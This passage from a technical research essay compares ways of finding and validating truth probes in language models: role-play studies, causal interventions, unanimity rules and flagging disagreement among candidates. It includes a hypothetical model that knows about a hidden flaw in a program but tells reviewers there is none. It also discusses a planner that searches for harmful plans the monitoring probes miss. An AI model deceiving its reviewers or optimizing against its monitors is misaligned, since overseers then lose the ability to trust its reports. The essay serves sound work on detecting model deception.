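On the last point they disagree with Burns and colleagues, who they think gave no evidence that CCS had found the model's own knowledge. The first result would help most with choosing a candidate, because a known difference in encoding would be a sign to look for. But they add that such a difference is less likely if language models only simulate characters.

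Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence about this difference. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* scores false claims on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Finetuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures raised the scores of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model gave the character's identity 98% of the time. When challenged, it defended these beliefs in only 14% of cases. More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs in 62% of cases.

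The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave broadly. This raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Shallow role-play therefore seems to leave the truth feature mostly intact, while some kinds of training change it.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes without any training. They fitted a supervised probe to Gemma 3 27B and included examples in which the model had been told to give opposite answers, so that the probe would not simply follow the model's output. They then replayed conversations in which a model claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god. The probe's readings on questions about those topics reversed, while its readings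 on general questions stayed roughly the same. In a debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched with the side being argued.

The answers changed much less after an openly fictional story, so the model may keep fiction separate from its own view but fail to do the same with the view of a character it is playing. CCS probes usually did worse than chance on the questions related to the conversation. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and small in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be more affected.

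The two studies may conflict because Lampinen and colleagues' conversations contained claims about the topics they tested, whereas a historical character's prompt mainly supplies an identity and a period. If so, a researcher should read the candidates outside any long conversation, and could also reject those whose answers reverse when the model takes on a role. That test would remove features that track the current speaker, but probably not the human-belief feature, because what informed people believe doesn't change when a model plays Darwin.

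Both studies also used roles whose errors people can recognize. Neither shows whether a model would store its own beliefs separately from those of an agent like the mistaken one in the first table.

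## Intervening on the model to see which candidate it uses

A probe can accurately read a feature that has no influence on what the model does. For example, a direction may carry information about truth as a by-product of some other computation, without any later layer using it, so changing it would not change the model's behavior. Such a direction could still pass every test of accuracy and coherence.

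In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations along a candidate's direction while the model runs and measures how the output changes. If the model relies on the candidate, the output should change predictably. Interventions can separate even candidates that agree on every available question. For example, the truth feature and the human-belief feature both have the value "yes" for "Are cats mammals?", but a researcher can switch one to "no" and leave the other alone if their directions are distinct enough. This makes the candidates disagree without anyone having to answer a hard question.

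### Removing, adding and swapping

Let x be an activation from a false statement, y an activation from a true statement, and r a candidate's direction, scaled to length one. The researcher can remove x's component along r (ablation), add more of r to x, or replace x's component along r with y's. The table uses x = (−2, 5), y = (3, 1) and r = (1, 0).

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
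| Remove | x − (r·x)r | (0, 5) |
| Add, with strength α = 4 | x + αr | (2, 5) |
| Swap | x + (r·y − r·x)r | (3, 5) |
| Replace the whole activation | y | (3, 1) |

Removal tests whether the model's output depends on the direction. It can mislead if activations usually have values far from zero along that direction. If true statements have the value 3 and false ones have 1, removal sets both to 0, which may affect later layers as an especially false statement would. Setting the value to its average of 2 avoids this. A swap uses only values that occur naturally along the direction, though the combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

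The size of a change in the answers is hard to interpret without a scale. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had models complete the phrase "This statement is:" and subtracted the probability of "FALSE" from that of "TRUE". Let D⁺ be the average difference for true statements, D⁻ the average for false ones, and D* the average for false ones after the intervention. The normalized effect is

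(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

The effect is 0 if the intervention changes nothing and 1 if the model then treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. Swapping the roles of true and false gives the effect in the other direction. The table compares two invented candidates when D⁺ is 0.6 and D⁻ is −0.4.

| Candidate | Probe accuracy | False statements, after adding | Effect | True statements, after subtracting | Effect |
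|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 95% | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Accuracy doesn't favor either candidate, but the model's answers depend much more on A. The calculation needs labels only to sort statements into true and false, and easy statements are enough.

### Effects on answers and on inference

To find which activations affect the model's answer, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same statement about Toronto. Activations at the end of the statement were among those that changed the answer. They then added or subtracted probe directions at those positions, using statements about what Spanish words mean. They scaled each direction so that adding it moved its own probe's output from the value for the average false statement to the value for the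 average true one.

| Training data | Type of probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

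The three types of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy would not have predicted these differences. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the two probes trained on cities alone had effects of 0.55 and 0.58 from false to true.

The direction in the last row came from text with no factual content and separates likely endings from unlikely ones. It still changed the answers substantially, perhaps because true statements about Spanish words are also the more likely ones. A large effect therefore doesn't show that a candidate tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

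A model might use a truth feature for inference as well as for its final answer. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with pairs such as the premise "December is during the winter for New York" and the conclusion that New York's shortest days are in December. They moved the premise's activations towards "false" in Llama-2-13b and read the conclusion with the same probe. The probability of conclusions that follow from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, while that of conclusions that contradict it rose. Logistic regression again had a smaller effect than the difference of means.

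This is better evidence of use than a changed "TRUE" or "FALSE", because the effect reached a different statement. However, in a separate experiment that changed the text, unrelated premises and strings of random letters often changed the probes' readings about as much as relevant premises did. These errors were roughly half as large when the probes' training data included premises. Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions play a causal part in inference, but that current probes don't justify attributing beliefs to models. The intervention also doesn't separate truth from human belief, since a person who stops believing a premise will also doubt what follows from it.

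Yu and colleagues obtained much larger effects with sets of directions they call truth cones. A single direction reversed at least 98.6% of the answers in each of five models, and random mixtures of five directions did nearly as well in the three largest. Removing the directions barely changed the models' responses to unrelated instructions.

Yu and colleagues optimized these directions to turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed, so the directions were bound to affect the answers. In their prompts, "Yes" was always the right answer to a true statement, so a direction for agreement would work as well as one for truth. When the models weren't restricted to "Yes" and "No", they sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". The directions therefore seem to affect the meaning of the answer and not just one English word, but they could still represent agreement rather than truth,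 because "Sí" also expresses agreement.

A direction can also classify statements accurately but steer the model toward wrong answers. Ying and colleagues added directions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one type of statement raised this ratio by about 5% on average. The general direction, which separates true from false statements well across all the types, lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, and that it also picks up variation related to flattering the user. If so, someone who only wants to monitor a model could lose the most useful candidate by rejecting those with weak effects on the model's answers.

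Other recent work on truth directions can help in planning an intervention, although, like Roger's removal of the difference-of-means direction, it measures only what probes can read. Poulis and colleagues found that directions fitted to bare factual statements were almost orthogonal to those fitted after a prompt asked whether the statement was correct, so a researcher should test a candidate in the prompt format that produced it. The layer matters too. In Vicidomini's 14 models, attention carries the clearest truth signal around the most readable layer, and one layer later the feed-forward component, which processes each position separately, starts writing against the truth direction. Removing the part of its output that lay along the direction restored readability in 17 of 18 interventions, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

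### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

Geometry explains the weak effects of logistic regression. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (t + f, f), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature. Subtracting the second number from the first gives t exactly, so the best reading direction is (1, −1). The first number alone gives the right answer only 84% of the time if f follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one.

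For steering, the order is reversed. Adding (2, 0), the difference between the average true and false activations, turns a false statement's activation into a true one's and leaves f unchanged. Adding (1, −1) changes the probe's output by the same amount but also lowers f by one. If f affects the answer too, the measured effect combines the effects of both features.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the directions that best read a concept with those that best steer it, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a series of directions ranging from one that corrects for other features to the plain difference of means. They set the strength of each so that all disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences equally, because a direction could otherwise seem important by causing more disruption. For truthfulness,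 the best reading direction changed the models' preference for true answers 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best reading directions ranked examples correctly 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than those that read best in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

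Before comparing candidates by their effects, a researcher should therefore convert each reading direction into a steering direction. One way is to multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the two-number example, if t and f both have a variance of one, this gives

(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

which is the direction of the difference of means. The covariance matrix needs no labels, so the conversion also works for candidates from an unsupervised search.

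The comparison should also include random directions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned correctness direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points over 617 questions. Steering along a random direction or one orthogonal to the learned direction had an effect of less than one point in each case, so disturbing the activations could not by itself explain the result.

### Redundant directions and unused pathways

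Mennen's example of 20 noisy copies of the truth shows how changing one feature at a time can miss features the model uses. Suppose the answer depends on the average of all 20 numbers. Changing one number from −1 to 1 moves the average only from −1 to −0.9, a normalized effect of 0.05. Each copy appears almost irrelevant, although changing all 20 reverses the answer. Candidates that agree on nearly every question should therefore be changed together as well as one at a time.

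The same information can also be stored at several positions in the text. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give the example of two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the activation at just one of these words in an early layer moved the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer, because the model could still use the other word.

Some interventions have the opposite problem and produce effects that the model's own computation would not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing part of an activation can change the model's output by activating a dormant pathway. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The second would change the answer if it were not 0, but it is always 0 in normal use. A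 false statement's activation is then (−1, 0) and a true statement's is (1, 0). Replacing the false statement's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the true statement's value turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is now 1, even though the model never uses that number to process truth.

Replacing the whole activation exposes the problem, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and the answer stays the same. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose using this replacement as the reference for every partial swap. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the effects of the remaining parts must add up to −2. In that case, the first part's large effect doesn't show that it represents the concept especially well.

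Training a direction to have a large effect tends to select parts of the activation that have more effect when swapped than the whole activation does. On one benchmark, a method that learns which part to swap had a median score two to three times the score for replacing the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the effect of the whole input instead of maximizing the effect. This is another reason to be cautious about the truth cones. An unsupervised search is less likely to inflate effects because it doesn't select candidates for them, but a candidate that outperforms the whole activation still needs an explanation.

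### Speech and belief

Even a flawless intervention identifies only the feature that drives the model's answers. Suppose a developer trains a model to give answers that human reviewers rate as correct. Given a program with a hidden flaw, the model represents the flaw internally, predicts that reviewers won't find it, and answers that there is no flaw.

| Intervention | Answer to the reviewers |
|---|---|
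| None | No flaw |
| Switch the truth feature to "no flaw" | No flaw |
| Switch the human-belief feature to "flaw" | Flaw |

The human-belief feature has a normalized effect of 1 and the truth feature has an effect of 0, so choosing the candidate with the larger effect would select the wrong one. This method would select the truth feature only if the model were honest, which is what the researcher wanted the probe to check. Someone who knew from other evidence that the model's answers followed the reviewers' beliefs could reject the candidate that drives those answers.

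Experiments on confidence show that a direction can affect a model's behavior without being the one that tracks whether the model is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then let them either submit the answer to a fictitious user or withhold it. In four models, the ratings usually predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options generally predicted both about equally well. In the activations of two Gemma models, the directions for the decision and for correctness were roughly orthogonal. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence changed its decisions to submit or withhold.

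### Choices that depend on the truth

A better test measures choices or predictions that succeed only if the model acts on true information. One such test uses the chess positions that experts misjudge. Suppose experts consider a position drawn, but the tablebase shows that White can win. The model plays White against the tablebase and may accept a draw before the first move. It is scored only on the result, so it gains nothing by pleasing the experts.

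The researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Check that the unmodified model plays on in many of the winning positions that experts call drawn, and accepts the draw in similar positions that really are drawn.
2. Switch each candidate's value for "White can win" and measure how often the choice changes and how many points the model loses.
3. Ask the model what a strong player would conclude about the position, and measure each candidate's effect on that answer too.
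4. Repeat the interventions with random directions and with the whole activation.

The next table shows the normalized effects one would hope to find.

| Candidate | Effect on the choice | Effect on the answer about a strong player |
|---|---|---|
| Truth feature | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Human-belief feature | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A feature the model doesn't use | 0 | 0 |

If no candidate affects the choice, the test is inconclusive, since the model may be deciding just by calculating moves. The choice also has to depend on the outcome, not on what an observer will think of it. If a model predicts that people will grade its decisions, its human-belief feature may also affect those decisions. Scoring predictions against later events avoids human graders, but a feature that tracks what the record will show, rather than what happens, can still pass the test.

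The closest experiments so far concern decisions to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates high from low confidence. The model's abstention rate was 66.5% when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. This shows that an internal signal can control a choice, but the direction came from comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, so the choice was partly built into it.

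Sadeghi and Becker come a little closer to measuring success, because they recorded whether the answers that steering replaced with abstentions had been right or wrong. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18–44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, and by only 1–7 points on correct answers. But it raised abstention by just 2–5 points on wrong answers that the models repeated consistently, which are the errors a user would most want to prevent. The models already abstained on most of the questions labeled "unknown", so the direction may track an inclination to abstain rather than a lack of knowledge.

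Neither experiment compares a truth feature with a human-belief feature, and no published test appears to do so using choices whose success depends on the truth. Researchers could start with models like those of Mallen and colleagues, and train one to state Bob's wrong sums when asked but use the correct sums when paying a bill that a program checks. They would then know which information drives the answers and which drives the payments, and could test whether interventions on the candidates reveal that difference.

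## Flagging disagreement instead of choosing

If interventions can't separate the last candidates either, the researcher can keep them all and act only where they agree. In the hidden-flaw case, one probe outputs "yes" and the other "no", and that disagreement is reason enough not to run the program. This approach needs no further trusted labels to choose between the candidates, but it leaves the questions they disagree on unanswered.

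### What unanimity guarantees

If the truth feature is among the survivors and they all give the same answer, that answer is also the truth feature's. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, call this the unanimity principle. It works without identifying which survivor is the truth feature, and an adversary who picks the questions can cause more abstentions but can't make a unanimous answer differ from the truth feature's. A unanimous answer can still be false, because the truth feature tracks what the model represents as true, which may be mistaken.

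Suppose the three remaining candidates are the truth feature, the human-belief feature, and a feature for what the user expects. We use each one to answer the same 100 hard questions, and the model happens to be right about every question. The three candidates agree on 82 questions. The truth feature differs from both others on six, the human-belief feature on eight, and the user feature on four.

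| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the human-belief feature | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Follow the user feature | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Follow the majority | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Answer only if all three agree | 82 | 0 | 18 |

Compared with the majority vote, requiring unanimity avoids six errors but gives up 12 correct answers. It is the better rule if an error does more than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is likely when someone is deciding whether to run a suspicious program, because not running it is usually safe. A doctor with an emergency patient, however, may have no safe way to abstain.

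If the search missed the truth feature, the other two candidates agree on 88 questions and are wrong on six of them. The number of open questions falls from 18 to 12 even though the guarantee no longer holds, so a low abstention rate is not a sign of success.

Each additional candidate can only increase the number of open questions. If seven wrong candidates each differ from the truth feature on 10% of questions, independently of one another, about 52% of the questions stay open. A researcher can measure the share of open questions in advance, without labels, by running the candidates on hard questions and counting how many they disagree on.

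Khani and colleagues tested the principle on translating English questions about US geography into database queries. Their program made no errors, although the data violated some of its assumptions, and it recovered 59% of the full queries. They also extended the rule to handle wrong labels. If at most two labels might be wrong, one can keep every candidate that contradicts no more than two, so that the truth feature stays on the list. The list is then longer, however, and its candidates agree on fewer questions.

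### Searching for a dissenting candidate

Checking for unanimity seems to require a complete list of candidates. In 2022 Fabien Roger, who thought that the list could be astronomically long, proposed searching for a single dissenter instead. To check an input such as a program:

1. Gather inputs that are clearly good, such as programs that people have verified line by line.
2. Search for a probe that obeys the consistency rules but labels the new input differently from the clearly good ones.
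3. Record how consistent the best such probe is.
4. Flag the input if that consistency exceeds a cutoff.

The score for an input x is therefore

score(x) = max consistency(f), over all probes f with f(x) ≠ f(clearly good inputs)

Training finds the maximum, much as it finds a CCS probe, so nobody has to list the candidates. The rule doesn't need the orientation bit either, because reversing a probe flips its labels for both x and the good inputs.

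We can check whether infinitely many candidates agree on a statement without listing them, by searching for a candidate that fits each possible label. Suppose each statement's activation is a single number, and each candidate is a cutoff above which statements are classified as true. Two statements known to be false are at 1 and 3, and two known to be true are at 7 and 9, so any cutoff between 3 and 7 fits these labels. To check a new statement at 8, we try both labels. Some cutoffs fit the label "true", but none fit "false", so all the candidates agree on "true". For a statement at 5, both labels fit, so some candidates disagree. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses the same two tests for linear classifiers in any number of dimensions.

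The next table applies Roger's rule to four programs when the only coherent features are truth and human belief.

| Program | Truth feature | Human-belief feature | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and looks harmless | Good | Good | No |
| Harmless but looks suspicious | Good | Bad | Yes, a false alarm |
| Contains a hidden flaw | Bad | Good | Yes |
| Contains an obvious flaw | Bad | Bad | Yes |

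Roger argued that the rule should never miss a bad input. If the model represents a program as flawed, the truth feature separates that program from the good ones, so the most consistent separating probe is at least as consistent as the truth feature. This assumes that the search finds that probe. CCS results can vary widely with the random start, so a failed search doesn't prove that no such probe exists.

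False alarms occur whenever a harmless input is bad according to at least one coherent view. They can also come from features unrelated to good and bad. If all the clearly good programs are short and the new one is long, a feature related to length may separate them, much as the probes of Farquhar and colleagues separated "Banana" from "Shed". The clearly good inputs should therefore include long and unusual programs, although these are the hardest to verify.

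A supervised version of the idea already existed. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener fit a classifier, fit it again while forcing it to give a point x the opposite label, and call the increase in training error the disbelief index. If the error barely increases, the data give little evidence about x's label, and the classifier should abstain. On five of six medical datasets, abstaining this way did better than the usual rule of abstaining near the classifier's boundary. On the Pima diabetes dataset, the error rate fell steadily to zero as the classifier used the disbelief index to reject more cases, while the usual rule never got it below 8%, however many cases it rejected.

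For a truth probe, the increase in CCS loss could serve the same purpose. If the best probe has a loss of 0.02 and forcing the opposite label on a program raises it only to 0.03, the researcher should flag the program. An increase to 0.15 would suggest that no coherent feature supports the opposite label. The comparison needs many more questions than the activations have dimensions, because otherwise a linear probe can usually fit the forced label without increasing the loss.

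### The price of never being wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener study selective classification, where coverage is the share of questions answered and risk is the error rate among those answers. They prove that no rule guaranteed to avoid errors can have higher coverage than unanimity. A rule with higher coverage would have to answer some question on which two survivors disagree, and the survivor that contradicts its answer could be the right one.

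They also bound the share of questions left open. After m correct labels on random questions, N candidates leave open at most

(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. To leave open no more than 10% of questions with 95% confidence, eight candidates need 86 labels and 1,024 candidates need about 7,100. The number of labels grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas the number needed to choose a candidate grew only with its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this is nearly unavoidable in the worst case. The bound also requires labels on the same kind of questions as those to be answered, so it offers no assurance about questions that nobody can label.

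A researcher who abstains may sometimes get the answer later, for example when an experiment finishes. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) study learners that must never make a mistake but receive the correct answer each time they abstain. Each abstention then eliminates at least one candidate, so N candidates cause at most N − 1 abstentions. In their example, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them. Ten patrons make 90 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings before he can predict every fight, even though the patrons can form 1,024 different groups.

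Allowing even one mistake considerably reduces the number of abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) describes a learner that follows the majority of candidates when the minority is small and abstains when it is large. For 1,024 candidates, permitting one mistake lowers the maximum number of abstentions from 1,023 to about 45. With ten permitted mistakes, the learner never has to abstain. The trade is a good one for weather forecasts, but not when a mistake means running malicious code.

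### Which candidates may block a decision

Roger's construction has one unrelated fact in each of d positions. For each unlabeled fact, some perfectly consistent direction reverses it. The rule therefore always finds a direction that disagrees, and it flags every unlabeled fact. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a related result for linear classifiers. On some distributions of questions, a rule that never errs has to abstain on essentially every new question, however many labels it has.

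Roger therefore wanted to ignore predictors that fall below some cutoff for salience or simplicity, without excluding the truth. Nobody knows where to put that cutoff. On Canavan and colleagues' political statements, political leaning was more prominent than correctness for most methods, so a strict salience cutoff could keep the feature for leaning and drop the one for truth. The remaining predictors might then all agree on a wrong answer.

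A loose cutoff lets irrelevant features block useful answers. For example, Schouten and Bloem's pleasantness direction was right 53% of the time, and the next direction 70%. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on 51% of the questions and be right on 72% of those. Requiring them to agree would leave about half the questions unanswered and make the remaining answers about two percentage points more accurate than the better direction alone.

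*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an evidence-based cutoff for which theories to consider. If several theories fit the data and one of them is correct, but we don't know which, the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is an upper bound on the true probability. When some theories fit the data better than others, only the plausible ones should count. The table shows four invented candidates, with each one's probability after some labels and its prediction about a planned action.

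| Candidate | Probability of being right | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 30% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is 3.3%, so a user who accepts up to 5% would go ahead. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the candidates by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the right candidate's initial probability, the probability that the right candidate never leaves the list is at least 1 − δ. If four candidates start out equally likely and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0125. Setting α to 0.012 keeps A, B and C, so the bound is 30% and the user should reject the action.

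This cutoff has an advantage over salience, provided that the truth feature was on the initial list and could have produced the labels. Two candidates that predict every label equally well keep their initial probability ratio, so the human-belief feature's prominence alone can't remove the truth feature from the list.

The same reasoning applies to a record feature, which here predicts recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, a small enough α keeps both this feature and the candidate that predicts actual harm. If the actual-harm candidate also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the rule can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false record would count against the actual-harm candidate, even though that candidate is the right one.

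Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chose among ten actions with partly unknown rewards and "exploded" if a reward was too high. When α was close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. The agent often exploded when α was close to 1, because the rule rarely blocked anything. Intermediate values did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. So the guarantee is real, but in this test the agent gave up most of the reward to get it. Bengio and colleagues say that how to limit this overcaution is an open problem.

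### How often unanimous answers are wrong

No published test appears to measure how often a committee of unsupervised truth probes abstains and how often its unanimous answers are wrong. Canavan and colleagues, for example, report how accurately their combined probes classify or rank statements, but not how often the individual probes agree. The closest evidence comes from repeated answers by language models and probes trained to predict errors.

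Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers per question from a medical question-answering system. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so unanimity was a poor sign of correctness there.

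Samples from one model share its misconceptions, which probably cause some of these errors. A truth feature would reproduce those errors too, so flagging disagreement between probes would not help. Probes also share the data and method that produced them, so several could agree about a statement that is neither true nor false because it describes an invented place. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a probe that outputs a set of labels from "true", "false" and "neither", calibrated to contain the right one at a chosen rate. A set with two labels means the probe is uncertain, and an empty set means the statement is too unusual to classify.

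Wang and colleagues detected some wrong unanimous answers by comparing the reasons given for the eight answers and by showing the system evidence against its answer. After seeing this evidence, the system changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 3.3–5.5% of its correct ones. The researchers combined these two signals, used labeled questions to set the cutoff, and answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%.

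How the members of a group disagree can also be informative. *DiscoUQ* (2026) fits a logistic regression to features of the disagreement among language-model agents, and reports answering far more questions at 95% accuracy than with vote counting. Activations also help identify which answers to trust. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding a probe of the model's hidden states to surface features of the text improved the ranking of answers by trustworthiness.

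| Source | Rule for answering | Share answered | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MedQA | All eight samples agree | 59% | 13.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, MedQA | All agree and pass further checks | 33% | 9.0% |
| *DiscoUQ*, general knowledge | Enough votes | 40% | At most 5% |
| *DiscoUQ*, general knowledge | Features of the disagreement | 66% | At most 5% |
| *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* | Surface features | 70% | 11.6% |
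| *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* | Surface features and probe | 70% | 7.4% |

Rows from different sources aren't comparable because their models and questions differ. Two other results are similar in size. A probe described in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) kept Qwen2.5-72B's error rate low until the model answered roughly 50–60% of questions. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), an ensemble of hidden-state probes for models that read text in images chose correctly between answering and abstaining about three quarters of the time.

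Requiring unanimity reduces errors when the judges differ enough. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had three AI judges grade proofs. On 600 new cases, 86% of the proofs that all three passed were good, compared with 78% of those that a majority passed. But in the earlier cases, requiring unanimity lowered the share of good proofs that passed from 91% to 78%.

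### Optimizing against the flag

Roger suggested that an AI system could search for the input with the highest value of

outcome(x) − large constant × score(x)

and thought that this might be fairly safe. The search would avoid anything that a coherent and prominent view counts as bad. It would also look for inputs that no candidate recognizes as bad, including any blind spots that the candidates share.

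The planner in the vault example exploited the human simulator in this way. Suppose 100 plans out of a million are harmful, but every candidate labels them harmless. A test on a few thousand random plans could easily miss them, but a planner that searches all million will choose one of them if it has the best apparent outcome.

In theory, such a search can't defeat a unanimity rule as long as the truth feature is on the list and the model recognizes the harm. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) analyzes a learner that must find a cutoff on a line while an adversary inserts questions. The learner predicts only when all surviving cutoffs agree. Leaving aside the effect of noisy labels, its expected number of wrong predictions stays below a constant, however long the sequence. But this result also assumes that the right rule is among the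 candidates.

A real truth probe only approximates the truth feature, and optimization pushes toward the places where the approximation fails. It can also lead to plans that the model itself misjudges, which no probe could flag. Bengio and colleagues list the first kind of failure as an open problem. Canavan and colleagues didn't test their methods against AI systems that deliberately interfere with them.

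Searching less reduces the danger. If the planner draws 100 of the million plans at random and picks the best unflagged one, the chance that the sample includes any of the 100 harmful plans is about 1%. The planner will usually end up with a less impressive plan, which people can accept only if nobody else is running the full search.
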